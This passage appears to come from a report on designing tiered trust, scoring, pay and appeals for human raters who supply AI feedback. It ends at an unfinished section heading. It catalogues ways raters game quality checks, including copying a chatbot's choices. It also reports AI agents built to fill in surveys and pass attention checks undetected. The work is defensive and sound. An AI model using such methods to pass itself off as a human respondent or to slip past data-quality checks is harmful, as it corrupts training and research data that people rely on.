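The method starts by assuming the majority is always right. Rater 1 then has 18 of 20 correct, or 90%, and Raters 2 and 3 each have 16, or 80%.

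The next step uses these accuracies to estimate the probability that each answer is right. A vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time counts as odds of 9 to 1, and a vote from one who is right 80% of the time counts as odds of 4 to 1. When raters agree, their odds multiply. On the two items where Rater 1 disagrees with the other two, the odds are 16 (4 × 4) to 9 in favor of the majority, so the majority is right with probability 16/25, or 64%.

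The method then scores the raters again, giving partial credit for uncertain answers. Rater 1 gets 0.36 of a point for each of those two items instead of zero, but slightly less than a full point for each of the others, and ends up with an accuracy of 89%. Raters 2 and 3 drop to 76%. These new accuracies change the odds on every item, which changes the accuracies again, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

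By the fourth round, the odds on the two disputed items favour Rater 1. The accuracies settle at 95% for Rater 1 and 72% for the other two, with a 72% chance that Rater 1 was right to disagree. This happens because Rater 1 agrees with each colleague on 14 items, while the colleagues agree with each other on only 12. One strong rater and two weaker ones would produce roughly this pattern.

The example gives each rater a single accuracy and assumes that A and B are equally likely to be right. The full method keeps a table for each rater, showing how often they give each possible answer for each correct answer. This can distinguish a rater who calls too many comparisons a tie from one who guesses.

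The method assumes that raters err independently and that most of them do better than chance. If Raters 2 and 3 had copied each other, their agreement would have looked like skill. The method also needs several raters on each item, which multiplies the cost of the data.

### Does it produce a better model?

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tried the method on AI feedback in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They used two public datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of chatbot answers. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 comparisons with up to six judgments each. They ran the Dawid-Skene steps with three possible verdicts (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and dropped the comparisons that came out as ties. In training, they gave more weight to the remaining comparisons on which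 the reliable raters agreed.

They trained two small open models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, using three methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a reward model. In each case they also trained a version on combined votes that counted every rater equally. They then used two automated benchmarks to compare the trained models' answers with those of older versions of GPT-4.

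Reliability estimates raised 32 of the 36 scores and lowered the other four by about one percentage point or less. Most gains were also small. For example, with DPO, the most widely used of the three training methods, the Llama model trained on MultiPref won 46.6% of its comparisons on the harder benchmark, up from 43.7%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed badly. One Llama model's win rate on that benchmark was 36.9% before any of this training and 6.1% after ordinary training, and reliability estimates brought it back up to only 26.1%.

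Dropping doubtful comparisons may explain much of the improvement. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% with plain votes to 29% with reliability estimates, so the second model learned from fewer and clearer comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the comparisons that raters had felt least sure about, without scoring the raters. That raised the Llama model's result from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the full gain. An employer could get part of the benefit by asking raters how confident they are.

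The individual scores are less reliable than the combined result. Most MultiPref raters had estimated accuracies between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few fell below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these raters had mostly judged too few items for a stable estimate, so a system that demoted everyone below 0.4 would mostly have demoted newcomers. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team treated all first judgments as one person's, all second judgments as another's, and so on. The gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that the method can identify good individual raters.

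Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that every comparison has one true preference, which raters report with varying accuracy. They describe this as a statistical device and say they don't mean to force a single correct answer on open-ended questions. But if 60% of raters like warm answers and 40% like plain ones, the method will still tend to treat the 40% as error-prone, however carefully they work. Gold items rest on the same assumption, because the employer writes down one answer and marks everything else wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a medication dose or a dead link, but on questions of taste, a score has to make some allowance for the rater's point of view.

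### Allowing for a rater's viewpoint

Community Notes, the programme on X, makes that allowance with a formula. It predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = global mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global mean is the average of all ratings, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not helpful. Raters who approve of most notes have higher leniency. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a single axis, which the software finds from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

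Suppose the global mean is 0.5, two raters each have leniency 0.1, and a note has quality 0.1 and viewpoint 0.4. The first rater has viewpoint 0.5, so the product of the rater's and note's viewpoints is 0.2 and the predicted rating is 0.9. The second has viewpoint −0.5, so the product is −0.2 and the predicted rating is 0.5. To estimate the note's quality from many ratings, the software subtracts the mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint product from each rating, then roughly averages what is left. A note that only one side likes ends up with a large viewpoint and a low quality. This is a form of bridging, an aggregation rule that favours items approved by people who usually disagree.

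Once the formula has removed viewpoint, every rater has the same influence on the quality estimate, including people who rate at random. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater to change this:

rating = global mean + rater leniency + (rater sensitivity × note quality) + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Sensitivity measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to quality after the formula has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. Someone whose remaining ratings rise and fall with the estimated quality of the notes has a sensitivity near 1 or above. For someone who ignores quality, it falls towards 0. The note's quality becomes a weighted average:

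quality = Σ (sensitivity × remaining rating) / (Σ sensitivity² + a small constant)

If one rater has a sensitivity of 1.2 and a remainder of 0.3, and another has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a remainder of −0.1, the plain average of the remainders is 0.1. The weighted version, ignoring the constant, is (0.36 − 0.05) / (1.44 + 0.25), or about 0.18, which is closer to the more sensitive rater's opinion.

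Goyal and colleagues first considered giving more weight to raters whose behaviour the old formula predicted well. This favoured the wrong people, because pure partisans and people who mark every note as helpful are very predictable.

The researchers tested the new formula on 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes by 412,000 people, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The new number seems to measure a stable trait. They split each person's ratings in half at random and used a simple method to estimate, from each half, how strongly that person's ratings responded to quality. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50, so an employer who promoted people after a few dozen judgments would be relying heavily on luck.

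Most raters' influence changed little. The median rater had 1.01 times the old weight, and the bottom 1% had 0.48 times or less. Even so, the new formula needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the old one's accuracy, with the largest reduction at 160 ratings. Goyal and colleagues measured this by taking notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings and estimating their quality from random samples of different sizes. However, they judged each formula against its own later estimate, so a formula that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also have done well.

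They therefore ran a simulation in which they set every note's true quality. When 30% of the simulated raters ignored quality, the error fell from 0.194 to 0.143, or by about a quarter. With no bad raters, it fell only from 0.107 to 0.101. This is better evidence that the formula finds real quality, though the simulated people behaved broadly as the formula assumes.

Two other tests simulated attacks on the real data. In the first, Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 active raters with ratings that were purely partisan, random or always approving. The new formula gave a randomly chosen honest rater a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen attacker about 96% of the time.

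In the second, harder test, the attackers kept their real histories, so many had already earned good scores. They then joined groups that rated the other side's best notes as unhelpful. The new formula reduced the damage to those notes' scores by 8% when each group had ten members and by 39% when it had 40. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate honestly to build up influence and then use it on a few chosen targets.

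Anyone building a system of levels has to decide how much influence newcomers start with. In Goyal and colleagues' formula, a new rater starts with a sensitivity of 1, which means full influence, and loses it only if the evidence is bad. Starting newcomers at 0 would make them earn their influence first. The researchers expect this to resist manipulation better but to take longer to reach a verdict on new notes.

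The approach could carry over to AI feedback, with viewpoint representing a preference for long or warm answers instead of politics. But it needs many raters to judge the same items. The average note in the data had about 123 ratings, far more than an AI company would normally buy for one comparison. A single axis may also be too few to capture tastes in chatbots. The formula still assumes that each item has one level of quality that everyone would see once viewpoint is accounted for.

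### Paying raters when there is no answer key

People work differently when their pay depends on a score. In peer prediction, an employer pays raters according to the statistical relation between their reports, without using an answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that such payments can give raters a reason to report honestly.

Two raters report whether each of a chatbot's answers contains a factual error. Half of the answers contain one, and a careful rater is right 80% of the time. Two careful raters give the same report with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so an employer who pays $1 for every match pays them 68 cents per answer on average. If both report "no error" every time without reading the answers, they always match and earn the full dollar.

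Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's idea is to treat each report as a forecast of the other person's report. If one rater reports an error, the employer forecasts a 68% chance that the other will too. If the first reports no error, the forecast is 32%. The first rater's pay depends on how good the forecast was:

payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the other rater reports an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first rater sees an error and the other is honest. Reporting the error earns 0.68 × (1 − 0.32²) + 0.32 × (1 − 0.68²), or 78 cents, on average. Hiding it earns 65 cents on average. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if both raters are honest, neither gains by changing behaviour alone.

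There is a second equilibrium, in which both raters always report "no error", and it pays more than honest work. If one rater always reports "no error", the other earns 1 − 0.32², or 90 cents, every time by doing the same, and only 54 cents by reporting an error.

The correlated agreement rule removes the advantage of always saying "no error". It gives a rater a point for matching a colleague on the same item, and subtracts a point if the rater's report on one item matches the colleague's report on a different item. Careful raters match on the same item 68% of the time and on different items 50% of the time, so they average 0.18 points. Raters who always say "no error" match each other in both comparisons, so they average zero. When there are more than two possible reports, the rule counts two reports as a match if they occur together more often than expected by chance.

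| What both raters do | $1 per match | Forecast payment | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | $0.68 | $0.78 | 0.18 points |
| Always report "no error" | $1.00 | $0.90 | 0 points |
| Toss a coin | $0.50 | $0.72 | 0 points |
| Report an error if the answer is long | $1.00 | $0.90 | 0.50 points |

Always answering "no error" is still an equilibrium under correlated agreement, because a rater whose colleague does so can expect a score of zero whatever they report. But raters have no reason to prefer it to honest work. The last row, which assumes that half of the answers are long, is more worrying. Length is easy to judge consistently, so raters who judge by length agree more often than raters who look for errors. Peer prediction rewards any signal that raters share, even one unrelated to quality. A few gold items in which the longer answer is correct would expose this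 shortcut.

Whatever signal the employer uses, it also has to choose how pay depends on it. Liu and colleagues compared two simple contracts with an ideal one in which the employer could see exactly how careful each rater was. One pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose score passes a threshold, and the other raises pay steadily with the score. With n checked items, the employer's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by a little over half under the bonus and by three quarters under rising pay. Liu and colleagues also proved that no contract can shrink the loss faster than 1/n.

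The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care only near the threshold. A rater well above it gains almost nothing from more care, and one far below it has little reason to try. This result comes from a mathematical model in which raters dislike risk and can choose any degree of care. Bonuses came out best in earlier work that allowed only a few fixed degrees of effort. Liu and colleagues did not test either contract on paid raters. Still, a level that raises the hourly rate at a fixed score is a bonus of this kind, and a company that uses levels could let pay rise gradually within each one.

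## Deciding what each level unlocks and when to promote or demote

Once an employer can estimate each rater's accuracy, it has to decide what a rater with a given record may do. That decision depends largely on how much damage someone could do at each level before anyone noticed. The table illustrates one possible design, and a real programme would have to adjust the numbers to its own tasks and budget.

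| Level | Evidence needed to enter | Power | Damage a bad holder could do | Share of work audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Identity check and paid training | Judges comparisons that never enter training | Wasted wages, leaked test questions | 100% |
| Junior | 16 of 20 gold items right | Ratings enter training at a quarter of the normal weight | Some noise in the reward model | 20% |
| Full | 16 of 20 new gold items right, after a month of steady work | Ratings count in full | Hundreds of wrong labels a week | 5% |
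| Reviewer | High accuracy in the subject, and 40 trial reviews with planted mistakes | Upholds or overturns other raters' judgments, which affects their scores and pay | Honest raters demoted, careless ones protected | 10%, plus every decision that would cost someone a level |
| Lead | Senior staff read the candidate's past reviews and test a trial rubric on other raters | Writes rubrics (the criteria for judging answers) and settles disputes | One bad rule repeated in thousands of judgments | 25% of rulings, plus every rubric before use |

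The audit rate falls as raters prove themselves, then rises again because the later powers affect other people's work. If a full rater judges 400 comparisons a week by tossing a coin, about 200 labels will be wrong, but the errors will be scattered and will largely average out. If a lead writes a rubric for 20,000 comparisons and one bad rule reverses the verdict on 3% of them, 600 labels will be wrong in the same way. The most careful raters will make these errors most often, because they follow the rubric most closely.

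Checking newcomers takes a lot of reviewer time. A thousand full raters produce 400,000 comparisons a week, so auditing 5% of them takes 20,000 checks, enough work for 50 reviewers at 400 each. A thousand juniors would need 200 reviewers. Trial work takes much less reviewer time to audit, because software can compare each choice with a known answer.

The trial reviews have to include sound judgments as well as planted mistakes, since a candidate who rejected everything would find every mistake.

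On accuracy alone, a junior's vote should get more than a quarter weight. If applicants are again half strong (right 85% of the time) and half weak (65%), those who pass one test are right about 82.5% of the time on average, and those who pass two about 84.6%. Independent votes are usually weighted by the logarithm of their odds of being right. By that rule, a junior's vote should count for about nine tenths of a full rater's. The lower weight protects against people who take the test carefully and then fake the work, but it also discards good information from everyone else. An employer who can wait would do better to hold back a junior's ratings and use them at full weight if the rater earns promotion.

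### What a second test adds

As before, a strong rater passes the 20-item test about 83% of the time and a weak one about 12%. If a second test uses new items and the errors are independent, a strong rater passes both tests about 69% of the time and a weak one about 1.4%. An applicant pool that starts half strong is then about 98% strong after both tests, and one that starts one-fifth strong is about 92% strong.

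The employer has now turned away 31% of the strong applicants, many of whom missed a pass mark by a single item. It can lose fewer by scoring the 40 items together. A pass mark of 33 out of 40 lets through 76% of strong raters and only 1.2% of weak ones, and both figures are better than with two separate tests. Separate tests reject a rater who scores 15 and then 19 but accept one who scores 16 twice, even though the first rater got more items right.

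Testing in steps still saves work, because candidates with little chance of passing can leave early. The employer could set a low passing score of 14 on the first test, which about 30% of the mixed pool would miss, and then require a total of 33 across both tests. The final result is almost the same as giving everyone all 40 items.

This arithmetic holds only if the same person takes both tests and does the later work. Someone who has a chatbot or an expert friend answer the gold items will pass the second test as easily as the first. Auditing a month of work between the tests gives the employer a chance to notice the cheating.

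### Why newcomers start with little trust

Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* why trusting newcomers until they do something wrong fails when people can easily open a new account, even though it would be kinder and often more efficient.

The model treats an online community as a series of random meetings between two people, each of whom can cooperate or cheat. Both gain 1 if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other person loses 1. After each round, some people leave and the same number join. Everyone can see each account's past actions.

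When nobody can change accounts, people stay honest if everyone cooperates with newcomers and with those who behaved well last time, and cheats anyone who didn't. This fails when accounts are free, because a cheat can take the payoff of 2, open a new account and be treated as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single mistake or vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

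A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established members, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Starting again is then costly enough that people prefer to keep a good name. If a share α of members leaves each round, the average gain per person is

average gain = 1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. When 10% leave each round, the dues cost the community about 5% of the possible gain, and when 25% leave, about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. High turnover, which is normal in AI rating, makes distrust more expensive.

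Entry fees let a community trust newcomers at once, but people differ in how much a given sum matters to them. A fee that would deter a rich cheat can shut out poor people who would have behaved well.

For AI raters, a fee of this kind often takes the form of unpaid time. In a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 53% said they received no pay for the tests that qualify them for jobs. One worker described passing a test and then getting no work. The design above pays for trial work, so the employer bears most of the cost of not yet trusting new raters. This weakens the deterrent a little, because a dismissed cheat who comes back still earns a wage, and the employer must offset this with a higher rate at later levels.

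Friedman and Resnick's preferred alternative was an account that each person can have only once. A trusted third party checks a person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them without learning which one. Others then know that the holder can't return under another certified name, but they don't know who the holder is. Contracting firms can check identities before paying anyone, so they could run a simpler version and trust newcomers sooner, though this wouldn't stop people from lending their accounts.

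### When honesty pays

Making raters earn trust gives them something to lose later. Whether that is enough to keep them honest depends partly on three numbers. Suppose a rater could gain g dollars this week by cheating, for example by letting a chatbot do the ratings and spending the time on another job. The employer catches cheating with probability q and takes away the rater's level, which is worth s dollars a week more than the level below.

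The future is uncertain, so the rater counts a dollar next week as only d dollars today. The discount factor d covers both impatience and the risk that the project will end. From next week onwards, the level is worth

s × d + s × d² + s × d³ + … = s × d / (1 − d)

Cheating puts that sum at risk with probability q, so it does not pay if

q × s × d / (1 − d) ≥ g

With q = 0.2, s = $50 and d = 0.9, the level's future value is $450 and the left side is $90. A rater who could gain $60 by cheating would do better to stay honest. If d is 0.5, the future value falls to $50 and the left side to $10, so the same rater would gain by cheating.

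A value of 0.5 may be realistic on some projects. Katya, the Mercor worker whose first project stopped after two days, learned a few days later that it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the income to rent a flat. "No warning, no guarantee, nothing," she told 凤凰网. Contracting firms can also close. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, a data annotation firm, is liquidating. A worker's good record at Sama is worth little unless another employer will recognise it.

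A fixed end date weakens the deterrent as the contract runs out. In the first week of a six-week contract, a patient rater has five more weeks of the level to lose, so the deterrent is 0.2 × 5 × $50, or $50. It falls to $10 by the fifth week and to zero in the last, however good the rater's record.

An employer could try to make up for short projects by paying more. To restore the $90 deterrent when d is 0.5, it would have to raise the weekly premium from $50 to $450. The workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours, or $435 a week, so the premium would more than double their pay. Letting raters carry their level from one project to the next would cost far less.

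More audits help too, and the chance of detection can be much higher than the audit rate. If a rater fakes ten judgments and the employer checks 5% of them at random, the chance of checking at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But the employer may not recognise a fake when it checks one, because a coin toss gives the right answer half the time and careful raters also make mistakes.

Demotion is an even weaker deterrent when raters can easily open new accounts. If a demoted rater can return to the same level in five weeks with a new account, demotion costs them only four weeks of the premium. With the original numbers, the deterrent drops from $90 to $31. The waiting time between levels therefore serves part of the same purpose as the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

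The condition only describes people who weigh costs and benefits in dollars. If an outsider pays someone thousands to bias a model, the condition won't stop them, which is a good reason to limit how much any one person can change.

### Effort before and after a promotion

Levels also affect how hard honest people work, and the best evidence comes from volunteers. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) studied Stack Overflow's badges, which appear beside a member's name but carry no powers. It used the site's complete activity records from 2008 to 2010 to examine a badge for voting 300 times and another for voting on 600 questions.

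Members' daily voting rose as they approached either badge, then returned almost at once to roughly its earlier rate. Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody cared about badges, because people tend to pass a fixed total during a busy spell and then slow down. But members close to the question badge also voted less often on answers, which a busy spell wouldn't explain. Their votes on questions were also significantly more positive before the badge than after it, so the badge may have changed how they judged questions as well as how often they voted. A company that promoted raters for completing a certain number of comparisons could expect them to do more comparisons, and do them hastily, as they neared that number.

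Goes, Guo and Lin (2016), in *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, found a similar drop on a large question-and-answer site with a ladder of ranks. Members worked harder before reaching a rank and much less afterwards, and the effect shrank at higher ranks. The study's appendix, *Online Companion for Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, follows 994 members and shows that they began to slow down before their awarded points reached the first rank, probably because they expected answers still awaiting a verdict to earn them the rest. Raters whose work is scored slowly may also relax early if they can predict their promotion.

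The drop isn't universal. Mutter's working paper on a German question-and-answer site, *The Impact of Goal Achievement on User Effort*, found that members put in more effort after earning a badge, as long as the next one was still a challenge. Anderson and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion with a mathematical model of a member who wants a badge but has other things to do. In the model, two badges worked best when they had equal value and were roughly evenly spaced. The best threshold was also high, at 75 rewarded actions for a member who would normally perform about five before leaving the site.

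Real powers may hold people's interest longer than badges. Bregolin (2024), in *Delegation as Incentive for Public Good Provision*, studied the right to edit other people's posts without approval on a site for English learners in the same network as Stack Overflow. In 2016 the site raised the threshold for this right from 1,000 to 2,000 points, so some members lost a right they had earned. Bregolin compared each member's activity above and below the threshold and found that people made more edits when they held the right. Their commenting, which didn't require the right, stayed the same, so the extra edits probably didn't come from a general rise in enthusiasm.

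Bregolin then simulated other thresholds, on a scale where votes earn about half the usual points. Members wrote about as many answers with a threshold of 750 points as with none. At 1,500 points, members with little or nothing on their profile pages wrote 41% fewer answers because the goal was too far away. When no member could ever earn the right, answers fell by 99%. The 99% figure is hard to believe, since in Jiang's simulation of Stack Overflow most contributors stayed even without the new powers. The 41% drop is more plausible, and it is a reason not to copy a threshold from a model like that of Anderson and colleagues, especially for contractors who may leave within weeks.

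Badges are permanent, so members risk nothing by putting in less effort once they have one. A level that brings better pay every week, and that raters can lose, gives them a reason to keep working carefully. Their effort should therefore drop less after they reach it, though none of these studies looked at paid raters.

### A record for each skill, with old work fading

Employers often promote people for success in their current job, which may be a poor guide to how they will do in the next one. Economists call this the Peter principle. Bregolin suggests that such promotions may still make some sense, because the prospect of more control motivates people. But when an AI rater is promoted to reviewer and reviews poorly, other people's records suffer. An employer can avoid this by offering excellent raters more money without making them reviewers.

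Reviewers also need a record in the subject they review, on the same principle as Codidact's separate abilities. A former worker on the platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were a business expert and that a non-expert had marked down their answers. In the design above, a reviewer of medical questions would have to pass a separate test before reviewing business questions.

Old work should gradually count for less. Someone with two good years behind them may have sold the account, started using a chatbot or failed to keep up with a new rubric. One method halves the weight of a checked judgment each time a set period, the half-life, goes by:

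weight = 0.5^(age in weeks / half-life in weeks)

The score is then the weighted share of correct judgments. Suppose a full rater has 20 audited judgments a week, and their accuracy suddenly falls from 85% to 50%. With a half-life of four weeks, the score is still about 79% after one week and takes four weeks to fall to 67.5%. With a half-life of one week, it falls to 67.5% after one week. The shorter half-life also makes the score much noisier, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for the longer one.

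An employer can use both scores. The slow score suits promotion, where a few weeks' delay does little harm. A sudden drop in the fast score should lead to more audits before any demotion.

The demotion threshold should also be lower than the promotion threshold. A rater whose true accuracy is 85% will, by chance, have a fast score below 80% in about 14% of weeks, but below 75% in only about 2%. If both thresholds were 80%, good raters would repeatedly lose and regain their level.

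A rater who returns after three months off has the same score but less recent evidence to support it, so a short paid retest is fairer than automatic demotion. Demoting raters for absence would fall hardest on those with disabilities or health problems. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 34% of workers reported a disability, and some said they had chosen data work because they could take breaks when their health required it.

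### Demotion and appeals

Many raters don't know what they have to do to keep their jobs. Only 14% of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said their employer had made the standards completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, and 88% of those weren't paid during the suspension. The two organisations tested the questionnaire on union members and spread it through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. The percentages may not hold for the whole industry, but the individual accounts show how these systems go wrong.

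One former Outlier worker logged in to find their account suspended for violating community guidelines. The worker emailed support and got what looked like an automated reply. They then sent a goodbye message to a favourite manager, who got the account reinstated after three months without work. The worker concluded that an automatic flag had been the only cause. Another worker described a colleague who lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and got the account back two years later. Withheld pay works like a deposit that a rater loses for cheating, but an employer that keeps the money has a reason to find fault.

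Raters can also score badly because their instructions are poor. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to be 97% accurate, although the guidance didn't cover the range of answers they saw each day. If the trusted answers are wrong 3% of the time, a perfect rater would only just meet that standard. When many raters fail the same item, the employer should check the item and the instructions before blaming the raters.

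Wrongful demotion is unfair, and it also weakens the reason to be honest. Suppose an honest rater loses the level by mistake with probability f each week, while a cheat loses it with a total probability of q. Honesty now protects less, because it lowers the risk only from q to f, and the level itself is worth less because it may not last. The condition becomes

(q − f) × s × d / (1 − d × (1 − f)) ≥ g

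With q = 0.2, s = $50, d = 0.9 and no mistaken demotions, the left side is $90, as before. If f is 5%, it drops to $47. An appeals process that immediately reversed four out of five mistaken demotions, and no correct ones, would bring it back to $78.

An appeals process need not take much staff time. Suppose a programme with 1,000 full raters demotes 20 in a week, and all 20 appeal. A reviewer who took no part in the original decision judges 30 of each rater's items again without seeing the earlier verdict. That makes 600 judgments, or about a week and a half of one reviewer's time. The rater should get an answer within days and keep earning at the old rate until then, but a demoted rater with power over other people's scores should lose that power immediately. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also call for appeals that are fair, independent and quick.

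Platforms have one serious reason to keep quiet about suspensions. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said they explain little to avoid helping scammers. A rater who learns which items were tests can tell others. The employer can limit this by showing the rater a few failed judgments, with the reasons, and then retiring those items. Writing replacements costs money, but an honest rater who gets no explanation can't improve or contest the decision.

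The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through digital platforms rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A person must make the most serious decisions, such as refusing to pay someone or leaving them without work (Montoya, *La UE cambia las normas y, a partir del 2 de diciembre*, 2026). Delivery riders and taxi drivers get most of the attention, but translation and many other services now run the same way (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). AI rating is similar enough that a company with raters in Europe should probably plan for human review. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026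 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026).

Raters can't appeal a demotion they don't know about. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork for months while invitations from clients dwindle. Search rankings and ratings affect who gets offers, and these workers have trouble seeing the decision that hurt them, let alone contesting it. An AI company could likewise demote raters without telling them by sending them fewer tasks. To prevent this, it could guarantee all raters at the same level equal access to available work, and treat any exception as a demotion that requires a reason and can be appealed.

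## How single raters game the system

A rater who cheats alone usually wants to save effort, collect points or harm the model. The table shows how the common tricks appear in the data and which scores fail to detect them.

| Aim | Trick | Trace in the data | Scores that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save effort | Toss a coin | About half of gold items right | Number of tasks completed |
| Save effort | Always pick the longer answer | Choices follow length | Simple repetition tests, peer prediction |
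| Save effort | Let an AI choose | Choices match a chatbot's, including its mistakes | Gold items, repetition tests, agreement scores |
| Collect points | Judge only easy items | Many skipped tasks, few long or disputed ones | Raw accuracy |
| Collect points | Work well until promoted, then stop trying | Accuracy falls after promotion | Entry tests, lifetime averages |
| Harm the model | Always pick the worse answer | Far fewer than half of gold items right | Number of tasks completed |
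| Harm the model | Work honestly except on one topic | Normal record overall, terrible record on that topic | Any overall score |

Raters who answer by coin toss are easy to catch, since they get at least 16 of 20 gold items right only about 0.6% of the time. Asking a chatbot for the answers takes little more effort and is much harder to detect.

### Raters who let an AI choose

The internal documents behind Cox's September 2026 article on OpenAI's contractors show that employers expect some raters to cheat by using AI. One document bars contractors who review other people's work from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are "not reliable", and from using AI themselves, even to correct grammar or translate. Reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They also may not tell raters why they suspect AI, since a rater who knows the signs can hide them.

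The evidence that raters do this comes mostly from anonymous contractors. One told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Two said people had lost their jobs over it. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts are good evidence that dismissals happen, but they don't give a rate.

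Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Cox reported that OpenAI declined to comment. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI to Do* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman also told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs.

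Researchers have better figures for people who do other paid tasks online. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used AI.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025, using only participants with approval rates above 98%. They considered a participant suspicious for admitting to AI use, for both copying questions out and pasting outside text in, or for pasting at least as many times as there were written questions. On the standard version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk met at least one of these criteria.

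Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents, programs that can fill in a whole survey by themselves. Their five best tests included typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Across seven platforms, the share of participants who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Of the 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% also failed at least one.

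A study funded by Prolific found much less, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

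These studies counted different things, so someone who writes an answer with a chatbot's help would count in Xu and Malkin's figure but could pass a test designed to find agents. All three recent studies found far more suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere. None of them covered AI feedback raters, who may earn more but also work under closer monitoring.

Attention checks no longer offer much protection. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed nearly all of them. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, then tested three open models small enough to run on one ordinary machine, and all three passed every attention check on the question pages. The code of the web pages helped the agents by indicating what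 kind of answer each question needed.

### Why accurate ratings can still be a problem

A rater who copies a chatbot that is right 90% of the time passes the 20-item gold test about 96% of the time, compared with 83% for a strong rater. The copier also does well on repeated items if the chatbot chooses consistently.

Peer prediction can also give a rater who copies a chatbot a higher score than a careful rater. In the earlier example of checking answers for factual errors, two careful raters average 0.18 points under the correlated agreement rule. A copier averages 0.24 points when paired with a careful rater, and 0.50 when paired with someone who copies the same chatbot.

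When raters copy their ratings from a chatbot, the employer loses the second opinion it is paying for, even if the copied ratings are more accurate. It could have asked the chatbot itself. Copying is perhaps not worth objecting to when the task is to spot a dead link. But if 300 of 1,000 raters copy one chatbot, each of the chatbot's mistakes enters the data as if 300 people had made it independently, and the reward model learns it. On questions of taste, the copied ratings don't show what people prefer at all.

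Some raters may use AI for only part of a task. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. The leading chatbots answered it easily, so the researchers think some participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. A rater could likewise choose a response at random and attach a chatbot's polished critique, so Anthropic's 2022 policy of choosing raters for their writing would be risky today.

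### Comparing raters with a chatbot

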